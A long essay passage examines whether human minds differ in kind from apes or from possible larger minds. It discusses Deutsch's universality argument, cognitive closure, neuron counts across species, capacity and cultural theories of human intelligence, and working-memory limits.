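The poor results of AIXI's approximations are weak evidence against Ruthenis, because the approximations are so slow that we can learn little from them about an efficient universal planner. But if a planner must also be efficient to be different in kind, universality alone is not enough.

Deutsch's view of prehistory also supports the commenter. He told Sana's interviewers that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanations, because he does not think they could have made their technology otherwise. The ability would then have existed for at least hundreds of thousands of years, and perhaps for one or two million, while technology improved extremely slowly. Deutsch thinks it evolved to help people learn behaviour from each other, and that they very rarely used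 it to think of a better way to build a campfire. If he is right, a species can cross the threshold and still have made almost no technological progress a million years later.

### Finite memory and ant brains

A brain, like a laptop, has finite memory, so strictly speaking it is not computationally universal. In the conversation with Walker, Deutsch answered that his own computer does exactly what a universal machine would do until it breaks down or runs out of memory, and that neither limit mattered for what he was doing. When people run out of memory, they can make more.

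The argument that people can add memory with paper and computers is good for running programs but less convincing for understanding, because the added memory is outside the head. If evolution has built in certain ways of perceiving or of using language, more external memory doesn't change them. Experiments are needed to determine how far paper and computers make up for a small working memory.

If even an ant's brain is computationally universal, as DragonGod granted, the human advantage must be in the software. Deutsch agrees, but he has to explain why clever animals do not have a little of it. Patel gave him the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it.

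Deutsch replied that genes can contain a program sophisticated enough to cope with situations the animal has never met. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that particular pattern of trees, but another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in its place, so he sees no creativity in the chase. He says that telling a story about a wolf takes much less sophisticated programming, and animals cannot do it.

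Patel worried that if cats have a limited form of creativity, humans may just have a less limited one. Deutsch's argument works only if creativity is all or nothing. He thinks it is, by analogy with other jumps to universality and because creativity and related abilities seem to have arrived together in humans. Neither reason rules out a mind that can create some explanations and not others. Deutsch also gave Patel no way to check whether the cat was following a program from its genes or having an idea.

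### Where the threshold would be

One of DragonGod's readers asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. Another reader expected the threshold to fall within the human range, reasoning that if it were far lower, an earlier species would have crossed it and started the growth of knowledge before humans did. The first species to cross the threshold would probably be just above it, and harmful mutations would leave some of its members below.

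Patel challenged Deutsch on this, citing a national survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can put a person below the threshold, but he thought a problem affecting so many people had to be one of software. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate, they learned languages they had never expected to speak.

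Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown feature that affects how adults treat them, perhaps between ages three and a half and four and a half. Patel pointed out that parents in different families would all have to respond to a trait that researchers have never identified. Pinker told Walker that studies of adopted children and of the genome can also separate genes from upbringing, and that nearly every measurable psychological trait is partly heritable. He added that the genes may work indirectly, for instance by making some people more likely to spend time in libraries.

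Deutsch's explanation of the twin studies is not very convincing, but he doesn't need it. When Walker asked whether the heritability of traits such as IQ limits his theory, he said it would if such traits were heritable. This concedes too much, because his argument already allows people to differ in speed and memory, and they could inherit those differences without differing in what they could eventually explain. He would only have to give up the idea that almost anyone who wanted to could learn quantum computing in an ordinary lifetime.

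### Following steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese questions by looking up rules in a book, without understanding any Chinese. In the same way, a person with enough paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and have no idea what it was about.

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search faster than an ordinary one. Deutsch told Sana's interviewers that he can go through it line by line and prove that it works, but he has no intuition of why. If a leading expert can have this trouble with an algorithm that humans invented, pencil and paper do not guarantee understanding.

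Ruthenis answers that people can understand a huge system by finding a shorter description of it. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. A small mind could then understand almost anything, provided that a short enough description always exists. Gustav Söderström, one of Sana's interviewers, asked Deutsch whether this was his view too. Deutsch said no, and that pencil, paper and computers solve the problem.

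Go may be a counterexample. One of DragonGod's readers pointed out that sometimes the only good answer to why one move is better than another is that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program, prefers it. Deutsch could reply that a list of a billion variations is a calculation rather than an explanation, so a superintelligence would have no explanation of the move either. He would be right if the list had no pattern. But if it has one that takes two hundred connected ideas to grasp, a mind with enough working memory might see the pattern while humans could only check the list.

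### Ideas that a mind cannot form

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a theory if the ways it can form concepts will never allow it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn thought humans are closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness. We observe our experiences by looking inward and the brain's matter by examining it in space, but neither method shows us both. He believed the connection was natural and that a different sort of mind might be able to understand it.

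This is a serious problem for the fourth step of Deutsch's argument. Another mind might explain what humans cannot, so a barrier to human understanding would not make part of the world inexplicable. Quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees cannot grasp it. Deutsch can answer that humans create explanations and chimpanzees create none, but this again assumes that the ability is all or nothing.

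It is hard to know what closure would look like from the inside, but Ruthenis thinks there would be signs. For example, we might see octopuses regularly doing things that turned out well for them and be completely unable to work out why. But people can usually understand what an animal is doing, even when the animal does it better than they can. The commenter who had brought up AIXI replied that animals and the universe did seem incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand them by accumulating knowledge and tools over a long time.

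DragonGod expected that humans could at least describe the problems they could never solve. A reader objected that Fermat's Last Theorem cannot even be stated in Pirahã, an Amazonian language. Its speakers could add the missing words, but only for ideas they were able to form. Being able to describe a problem also does not tell people whether they can solve it. Humans can state the problem of consciousness, but it would look equally unsolved today whether the solution were a century away or, as McGinn argues, impossible for humans to find.

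Deutsch's device for the person who cannot feel love suggests another reply. If an alien had circuits for an idea that humans cannot form, humans could copy the circuits and connect them to their own brains. Perhaps they could, if they had the alien to copy from, but that would show only that humans can *become* able to understand the idea. By the same standard, an ape is already a universal explainer, since Deutsch thinks someone could alter its brain to run a human mind. To set humans apart, he has to assume that they could invent the missing circuits without help, which is very close to assuming that they can create any knowledge.

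## Did bigger brains make humans different in kind from other apes?

Deutsch attributes the difference between humans and other apes to the program that human brains run. A simpler explanation is that human brains are about three times as large. If more of the same tissue was enough to make language, mathematics and engineering possible, then an increase in quantity produced a difference in kind, and a further increase might produce another.

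### Counting neurons

A brain's weight is a poor guide to its number of *neurons*, the cells that process and pass on signals. To count neurons, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues grind pieces of brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float free. They stir the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples. They use an antibody that attaches to neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons. From this they calculate the number of neurons in each piece, and they add the pieces together to get the total.

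Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used this method on one African elephant (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues used it on one whale (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025) and also list a neuron count for the chimpanzee's *cerebral cortex*, the folded outer layer of the brain that scientists associate with complex thought. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain.

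| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | unknown | 37 billion or about 3.5 billion (disputed) |

The human total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, whose counts are consistent with a true average between 73 and 99 billion neurons. Another laboratory applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the chimpanzee total.

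In most mammals, neurons get larger and more spread out as brains get bigger, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain mass. Primates largely avoid this. In the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, the number of cortical neurons in whales and their hoofed relatives is proportional to brain mass to the power 0.6, so doubling the mass multiplies the number of neurons by about 1.5. In primates the exponent is 0.93, and doubling the mass multiplies the number by about 1.9. A giraffe-like animal with a brain as heavy as a human's would have only about 2 billion neurons in its cortex.

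Herculano-Houzel's best-known conclusion is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the usual ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the *cerebellum*, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, but not more than expected for a primate brain of that size. The primate formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human, about 50% more than the 16 billion counted. The cell counts therefore give no sign of a special human design, although they do not show how the cells connect.

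### Elephants and whales

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, which counts against any rule linking intelligence to the total. However, 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that human abilities are linked to the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

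This is plausible, but their earlier rule counted neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, which would rank the elephant above humans, with about 256 billion to our 85 billion. They had a reason to exclude the cerebellum. Mammals usually have about four neurons there for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45, perhaps to control its trunk or process very low-pitched calls. But they narrowed the rule after seeing the elephant's neuron counts, so the elephant is weaker evidence for the new rule than if they had predicted the result.

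An older measure compares an animal's brain mass with the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans rank first, with brains seven or eight times the expected mass. However, the measure also ranks elephants level with squirrels, and capuchin monkeys above the great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the human number counted in the same way. They studied ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands and used *stereology*, counting cells in a sample of thin slices and scaling up to the whole. If they are right, a species that has never made a stone tool has far more cortical neurons than people do, and the narrower rule fails too.

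Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are much too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, while an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's sampling, which used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one in each sampled spot. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale. The formula for whales and hoofed animals gives about 3.5 billion neurons for a pilot whale with the average brain mass in their sample, less than a tenth of their estimate.

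Stereology itself can work well. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) found that it gave similar results to two versions of the grinding method on a chimpanzee's main visual area. The two minke whale studies also roughly agree on the number of supporting cells, which are so much more common than neurons that even a small sample would include plenty of them. This fits the explanation that the earlier study sampled too few neurons. The low figure for pilot whales is therefore more likely, but it is a prediction, and the minke whale count comes from half the brain of a single animal.

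Neurons are not interchangeable between species, even when they are counted accurately. A baboon has 2.9 billion neurons in its cortex, and a minke whale has slightly more. But the whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer contact points than a giraffe's, and they may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), a contribution to a dispute about the intelligence of extinct animals, describes the evidence for neuron counts as ambiguous even among primates.

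Differences between people are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of neurons alone sets humans apart. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies of the human cortex, which found between 10 and 25 billion neurons, between 14.7 and 32 billion, and between 7.2 and 14.4 billion. Some of this spread must be counting error. If even part of it is real, some people have nearly twice as many cortical neurons as others, and nobody thinks the people at the bottom of the range have chimpanzee minds, even though they have hardly more cortical neurons than a chimpanzee.

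### The case for general capacity

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, give the most detailed argument that an increase in quantity was enough to produce human intelligence. They define *information capacity* as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its systems, such as memory, attention and learning. They think genetic changes raised this capacity across the whole human brain, probably by increasing the density of neurons in the cortex. On this view, the psychological differences between humans and other primates are differences of degree, but Cantlon says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

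Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call silver-bullet theories, which credit human intelligence to one special ability, such as understanding other minds, imitating or building nested sentences. They object that a special ability for grammar would not explain mathematics or toolmaking, and that children have to learn most of what sets humans apart. Since each theory names a different ability as the single key, at most one of them can be right. A theorist could combine them into a list of separate adaptations, but would then have to add to the list whenever someone found another difference.

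Their most important objection is that the evidence for these theories is confounded, because another difference between the species could explain the same results. Every test uses memory, attention and learning, whatever else it is supposed to measure. If chimpanzees could imitate as well as children but remembered less of what they saw, they would still do worse on a test of imitation. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only the children, aged three and four, learned all three. A theorist of imitation could take this as evidence that imitation is a human speciality, but we would expect the same result if the animals could not remember all three stages.

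If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, other primates should have partial success at abilities that seem uniquely human, and they generally do:

- **Other minds.** Primates can take account of what others see and want, but they cope less well with hidden states such as false beliefs. Children usually pass false-belief tests, which involve predicting what a mistaken person will do, by about five. Their ability to handle several relations at once, measured without any reference to minds, accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related differences in these tests between three and five.
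- **Tools.** Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, more than any other non-human species. But they rarely use one tool to make another. After learning to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap, they can manage a similar tube but not one that looks quite different.
- **Nested patterns.** When researchers taught people and macaques sequences of symbols, the people tended to treat them as one pair inside another. The macaques did so only after extra training. Crows and their relatives did at least as well as the macaques.
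- **Language.** A young bonobo understood the difference between "put some water in the coke" and "put some coke in the water". It had trouble with longer requests that joined two things, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

The theory also predicts that humans will do better on very simple tasks, which have no obvious connection with any special human ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected results like these:

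| Task | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out of three objects, 90 per cent correct | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials. Monkeys: 3,508 trials | Children aged 3–5: 203 trials |
| Tell two sequences apart, 90 per cent correct | Macaques: 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Learn to recognise pictures | Baboons: 3,500–5,000 in three to five years | More than 2,500 in five hours |
| Repeat a sequence of tapped places | Baboons: three or four places | Six places |

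Reversal learning shows how a difference in degree might become a difference in kind. An animal learns that food is under one object and not another, and then the experimenter switches which object hides the food. Among 79 primate species trained in the same way, apes learned a general rule, roughly to switch when a choice stops yielding food. Lemurs and their relatives had to learn each new arrangement from the beginning. A lemur can also learn any single arrangement, but an ape with the rule can adjust to the hundredth swap in a few tries.

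These comparisons have confounds too, and part of what looks like raw capacity may come from language. Children can often understand instructions, and adults can name each picture, while animals have to work out from rewards what the experimenter wants. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction makes children learn faster and that words may help adults remember. They cite the tapping task because it gives people less chance to use words, and the human advantage there is much smaller than in the picture experiments.

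Capacity may also explain too much, because researchers can attribute any animal's failure to a lack of it. To rule this out, they would have to measure capacity separately and use it to predict which tasks each species will fail. Cantlon and Piantadosi call for causal tests but admit that measuring capacity directly is difficult.

### Why a fourth item might matter

To show how a small increase in memory could have a large effect, Cantlon and Piantadosi consider a learner looking for patterns. The learner can't tell that a pair is repeating from AB or ABA, only from ABAB. A learner who can hold only three items in memory will therefore never see the repetition.

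Cantlon and Piantadosi made this idea precise with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that would produce a given sequence, using basic operations such as pairing, repeating and reversing. If the shortest program is longer than the sequence, the learner might as well memorise the sequence and will learn nothing that applies elsewhere. "Repeat AB twice" takes at least as much room as ABAB, while "repeat AB twenty times" is much shorter than the forty letters it replaces. When they compared every possible sequence with its shortest program, they found that programs generally became shorter than the data only when memory could hold more than four or five items. With less memory than that, even a perfect learner would find very little structure in the world.

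Many important kinds of thought require holding at least four items in memory. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" does, because it compares one pair with another. So does recognizing a nested pattern such as AABB, since the shorter version, AB, looks the same as simple alternation. On this account, a modest increase in memory could make analogy, grammar and counting possible together, which would make it a gain in kind by the opening test.

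Where the threshold falls depends on the model. A model with a shorter way to write "repeat" would find patterns in shorter sequences, and nobody knows which operations are basic in a brain. Children's development does not fix the threshold either. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children become able to handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five, but they also cite work that dates the ability to handle explicit relations of this size to age eleven. Chimpanzees can hold more than four items in some tests of working memory, so a limit of four would not clearly separate them from humans.

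The model is also about finding a rule, which can take more memory than following one. A finite automaton can check an alternating row of any length while remembering only the last letter. If someone else supplies the rule, a learner with a small memory may be able to use it well.

Cantlon and Piantadosi support their case with two theorems about computers. The first is the space hierarchy theorem. The second is that machines whose memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, for an input of length *n*, can do no more than finite automata, so crossing that threshold makes a difference in kind.

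Neither theorem applies very well to apes. For an input of a billion symbols, log log *n* is only about five bits, far less memory than any animal's brain has. The space hierarchy theorem is about memory that grows at different rates, whereas humans have a fixed multiple of the neurons chimpanzees have, two or three times as many. The bracket-checking machine is a closer comparison, and with two kinds of bracket it gained only one level of depth for each extra bit. The theorems prove that memory can change what a machine is able to compute, but give no reason to expect a jump between a chimpanzee and a human.

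### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that there is a real break between human and animal minds, and that only humans can reason about higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. Sameness between two cups is an ordinary relation. A higher-order relation holds when the two cups are related to each other in the same way as two shoes.

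Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that animals sometimes pass tests of this kind. Chimpanzees do much better after learning tokens for "same" and "different". A chimpanzee that gives both a pair of cups and a pair of shoes the "same" token can then compare two tokens instead of four objects. This is a form of chunking, and the improvement is good evidence that the amount of information was part of the difficulty. Children under about four also succeed only when someone gives them words for the relation.

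However, defenders of a sharp break could say that the chimpanzee is no longer comparing relations, only checking whether two tokens match. Crows and their relatives are better evidence against such a break, because they can match pairs by shape, colour or size without learning any tokens. But a bird might do this by noticing that two identical shapes look less varied than two different ones, and choosing whichever pair looks about as varied as the sample. That method would be much harder to use to see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse.

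An experiment could help decide between the two views by keeping the relation the same and varying how much the animal has to remember. If apes solved hard analogies once all the objects stayed in view, capacity would be the better explanation. If they failed however little they had to remember, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli would have a strong case. Animals' successes so far make it doubtful that they have no higher-order reasoning, but the tasks they have solved are too simple to show that more memory would give them the human kind.

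### Knowledge from other people

Another explanation is that humans learn far more from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone. If humans simply had greater general capacity, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of problem.

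Cantlon and Piantadosi have a partial answer. They cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three, so it would not be surprising if children of two and a half only matched apes on the physical tests. They also argue that social learning requires more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. That might explain the children's lead on tests of imitation. Even so, the cultural explanation predicts an early lead that is mainly social, while the capacity theory needs an extra assumption to explain it.

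The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a prominent defender of the cultural view, which attributes much of human success to knowledge that groups build up over generations. This lets each person use many techniques that nobody could have invented alone in one lifetime. Some of the evidence reviewed in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) fits this view well. Children can use a wide range of tools by age four or five, but until they are eight or nine, they are no better than other animals that use tools flexibly at working out how to bend a wire into a hook. A crow has solved the same problem. Adults often don't understand well how even simple tools work.

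People also copy steps that have no obvious purpose. If someone needlessly taps a box before raking out a reward, human observers tend to tap it too, while chimpanzees skip that step. Copying every step is sensible in a society full of techniques whose workings are hard to see, because a step that seems pointless may be the one that makes a plant safe to eat.

Laland and Seed think culture is only part of the explanation. They find no trait that is unique to humans and sufficient by itself to explain human abilities. Humans are unusually good at many things, and these abilities strengthen each other. In planning, for example, western scrub-jays can store food in a room where they expect no breakfast, and apes can choose a tool that will be useful only later. Children of three or four can also prepare for more than one possible future. When a reward might fall from either of two exits, they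 hold a hand under each, which apes have not been found to do. Language lets people discuss such possibilities and plan together.

Culture alone also cannot explain the difference, because apes raised among people do not learn language as well as children do. In one study, researchers taught a child and a bonobo language in similar ways from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing at about the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The exact numbers mean little with only one animal of each species, but other language-trained apes have also stayed at roughly the level of a two-year-old child after years of teaching. Something in the human brain makes it much easier to learn what other people know.

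However, human brains had reached their present size long before anyone farmed, wrote or built a rocket, so brain capacity alone cannot produce these things. Most plausibly, larger or better brains allowed people to learn and remember much more from each other, and the knowledge that built up accounts for most of the visible gap between humans and other apes. Even a modest difference in brains could then lead to civilisations that differ enormously.

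### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, as one might expect if extra brain tissue makes a species more intelligent. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. On the usual IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3.6 points above average.

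The correlation does not establish that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Good childhood nutrition, for instance, could increase both. Volume may also be a poor measure of neuron numbers within a species. Among the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a heavier brain need not have more neurons.

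Evidence from other species is also mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites support for the effect in guppies that researchers bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. In humans, indirect measures of neuron numbers suggest a moderate effect that differs markedly between men and women.

None of this refutes an explanation of human evolution based on brain size. Cantlon and Piantadosi explicitly make no claim about differences within a species, because these might have different causes from the differences between species. People's brains vary in size much less than a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's, so brain size could have a weak effect among people even if tripling it had a strong one. For the same reason, we can't use the correlation among people to predict what tripling it again would do.

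### One case of scaling

In human evolution, a very large gain in ability accompanied a threefold increase in neurons, with no obvious change in the kinds of cells or in how their number scales with brain size. This counts against the idea that such a gain would need a brain thousands of times larger. Size alone is not enough, however, since elephants and whales evolved far larger brains than humans without producing anything like a civilisation.

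It is much harder to say how much of the human gain came from the extra neurons, because humans also have a longer childhood, different hands and vocal tracts, and possibly important changes in wiring. Language and culture developed along the way and altered the conditions in which later brains evolved. Nobody can rerun human evolution and change only the size of the brain, the way an engineer can train a small and a large version of the same system and keep everything else the same.

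Chimpanzees and humans also give us only two points on a graph, which could be joined by a straight line, a curve that keeps getting steeper, or a flat line with one sudden step. Data from the extinct species in between would help us choose, but we can't test their memory and have to infer their abilities from skulls and stone tools.

Whether more capacity would produce another gain like the human one depends on how ability grows with capacity. If it grows steadily, minds larger than ours should be more capable, and Cantlon and Piantadosi think some patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. If most of the human gain came from crossing one low threshold, such as being able to compare four items at once, humans have already crossed it, and a mind with ten times the capacity would have to cross another threshold to make a comparable jump.

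## Does a larger working memory bring broad gains or narrow ones?

If room for a fourth item in working memory helped to make human thought possible, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's model suggests, room for a sixth or a tenth might let people solve more problems. Psychologists can look for such effects in people, who differ in how much they can hold in mind and can greatly raise their memory-test scores with practice. The results seem to conflict. People who do well on working-memory tests tend to reason better about nearly everything, but people who train their working memory improve at very little besides the training task.

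### Why the usual figure is four

The oldest measure is the *memory span*, the length of list a person can repeat correctly about half the time. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and partly as a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four.

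The figures differ because of chunking. Someone who hears the letters F, B, I, C, B, S, I, B, M, I, R, S may notice the names of two American government agencies and two companies, and then has four things to remember. A psychologist who counted letters would record a capacity of twelve. Silently repeating a list also raises the score.

Cowan therefore looked for situations in which people could neither group items nor rehearse them. An experimenter can show so many items at once that nobody has time to group them, or have people repeat one word while a list plays. The limit also shows up as a sudden change in performance. People count up to about four objects quickly and accurately, but become slower or make more mistakes with larger numbers. People also tend to recall a long list in groups of about four. The best argument that the limit is real is that such different methods give similar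 results.

Cowan's team later tested the idea with a simple model, which Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes. In the model, a person has a fixed number of slots, each holding one item, and guesses about anything not in a slot. Suppose someone with four slots sees eight coloured squares and then has to say whether one of them has changed. Half the time the square is in a slot and the person knows the answer. The rest of the time the person guesses, and half the guesses are right, so the score is 75 per cent. A fifth slot would raise it to about 81 per cent.

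The number of items people can hold still depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* puts it at about eight digits, six words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Chunking and silent repetition can explain the high figures for digits and words, but the low figure for cubes is harder to explain if every object takes up one slot. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that the real limit is a fixed amount of attention, spread over everything a person is holding, but no agreement on how to measure it.

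*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments by Chen and Cowan in which recall depended heavily on the test conditions. When people could not rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. When they could rehearse and had to get the order right, they recalled about eight words, and learning the words as pairs made no difference. "About four" is therefore an average over carefully controlled tests, and people can remember more or less than that in everyday life.

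### How many variables fit in one thought

The psychologist Graeme Halford measures the difficulty of an idea by its *relational complexity*, the number of variables someone has to consider together to understand it. Statistical interactions make good test problems because the pattern disappears if any variable is left out.

Suppose people rate iced cakes out of ten. Chocolate cake gets 8 fresh and 7 frozen, while carrot cake gets 8 fresh and 5 frozen. Freezing lowers the rating by one point for chocolate cake and three for carrot cake, a difference of two points. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freezing depends on the flavour.

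Now suppose that without icing, freezing lowers the rating of chocolate cake by one point and that of carrot cake by six. Carrot cake then loses five points more than chocolate cake, compared with two more when the cakes have icing. To understand this three-way interaction, you have to think about freezing, flavour and icing together. For a four-way interaction, suppose that these ratings came from adults, and that icing reduces the difference between the two losses by three points for adults but by only one for children.

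| Interaction | Variables | Ratings in the chart | What the reader has to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 2 | 4 | How the effect of freezing depends on flavour |
| Three-way | 3 | 8 | How that dependence changes with icing |
| Four-way | 4 | 16 | How the change differs between adults and children |
| Five-way | 5 | 32 | How that difference varies between, say, two countries |

In *How many variables can humans process* (2005), Halford and his colleagues gave problems like these to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading such data. The participants looked at a bar chart and had to choose the words that correctly completed a description of it. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

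The amount of reading does not easily explain the fall in performance, because the researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had as many bars and about as much text. They also worded the descriptions so that participants could treat the difference between fresh and frozen cake as a single preference, in effect giving them a ready-made chunk. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information* (2005) reports that participants' confidence fell along with their performance.

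Anyone can calculate a five-way interaction on paper by subtracting the 32 ratings in pairs, then subtracting the differences in pairs, and so on for 31 subtractions. The result is a single number, which the person who calculated it may be unable to put into words. A mind with room for six variables might see the pattern directly. That would be a qualitative gain wherever people have to understand a situation without the time or tools to break it into parts, although nobody knows how many important problems have this form.

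### Working memory and reasoning

*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. People with better working memory tend to have more of it, but psychologists disagree about how strong the link is. In 2005 Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined many studies and estimated the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at 0.48. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway replied that year with an estimate of 0.72 for working memory and reasoning. A correlation of 0.48 means that two abilities share about 23 per cent of their variation, and a correlation of 0.72 means that they share about 52 per cent.

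Much of the gap arises because the teams correlated different measures. *Working-memory Capacity and the Evolution of Modern Thinking* (2007) explains that any single test of working memory also measures something else, such as skill with numbers. Kane's team used what several memory tests had in common, which removes most of the effect of these other skills. The higher figure is therefore probably closer to the true relationship between the underlying abilities, but it still leaves about half of the variation in reasoning unexplained.

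The link extends well beyond puzzles. Ni, Gathercole and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training*, list reading comprehension, mental arithmetic and school achievement among the things associated with better working memory. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children aged four to eight on second-order false beliefs, such as what Ali wrongly thinks Ayşe believes. A memory test in which the children had to remember some things while working on others was the best predictor of success, better than their grasp of nested sentences.

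These correlations describe average scores. A person with room for five chunks might solve some problems that a person with room for three could never solve in their head, or might solve the same problems with fewer mistakes. Either difference could produce the correlations, but only the first would be a qualitative gain.

### Can a mind with two places think recursively?

The anthropologist Dwight Read thinks the difference between chimpanzees and humans is of the first sort. *Working Memory* (Read, 2008) argues that chimpanzees can deal with only two concepts at a time, or at most three. His evidence includes how they crack nuts, which requires combining a nut, a hammer and an anvil, and how fast and for how long their minds develop. He concludes that they lack the capacity for *recursion*, which means applying a process to its own results or putting a structure inside another of the same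 kind. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans had the same limit, working memory must have grown during human evolution. Read finds signs of this growth in stone tools and thinks it led to qualitative differences between the species.

But some kinds of recursion need hardly any memory. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* distinguishes *tail recursion*, which adds each new step at the end, from *nested recursion*, which interrupts one structure with another. Counting by ones is tail recursion, and a person can continue indefinitely while remembering only the current total. "The mouse the cat chased ran" is nested, so the listener has to keep the mouse in mind until the clause about the cat ends.

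Even nested recursion needs little memory if the nesting is shallow. A listener can follow the sentence about the mouse by holding two animals in mind, which Read thinks chimpanzees can do. As with the bracket-checking machines, a small memory limits the depth of nesting but still allows some. To explain the gap between the species, Read would need to show that shallow recursion is not much use, or that chimpanzees have no room left for it once they are holding everything else a task requires.

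He may also have cause and effect backwards. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* tested how well people noticed a wrong sound in sequences made from two sounds. The results fitted a theory that people compress a sequence into its shortest description, using repetitions of repetitions, better than they fitted a simple count of repeated sounds. If humans can build chunks out of chunks and chimpanzees cannot, humans would appear to have a larger working memory even if both species could hold the same number of chunks.

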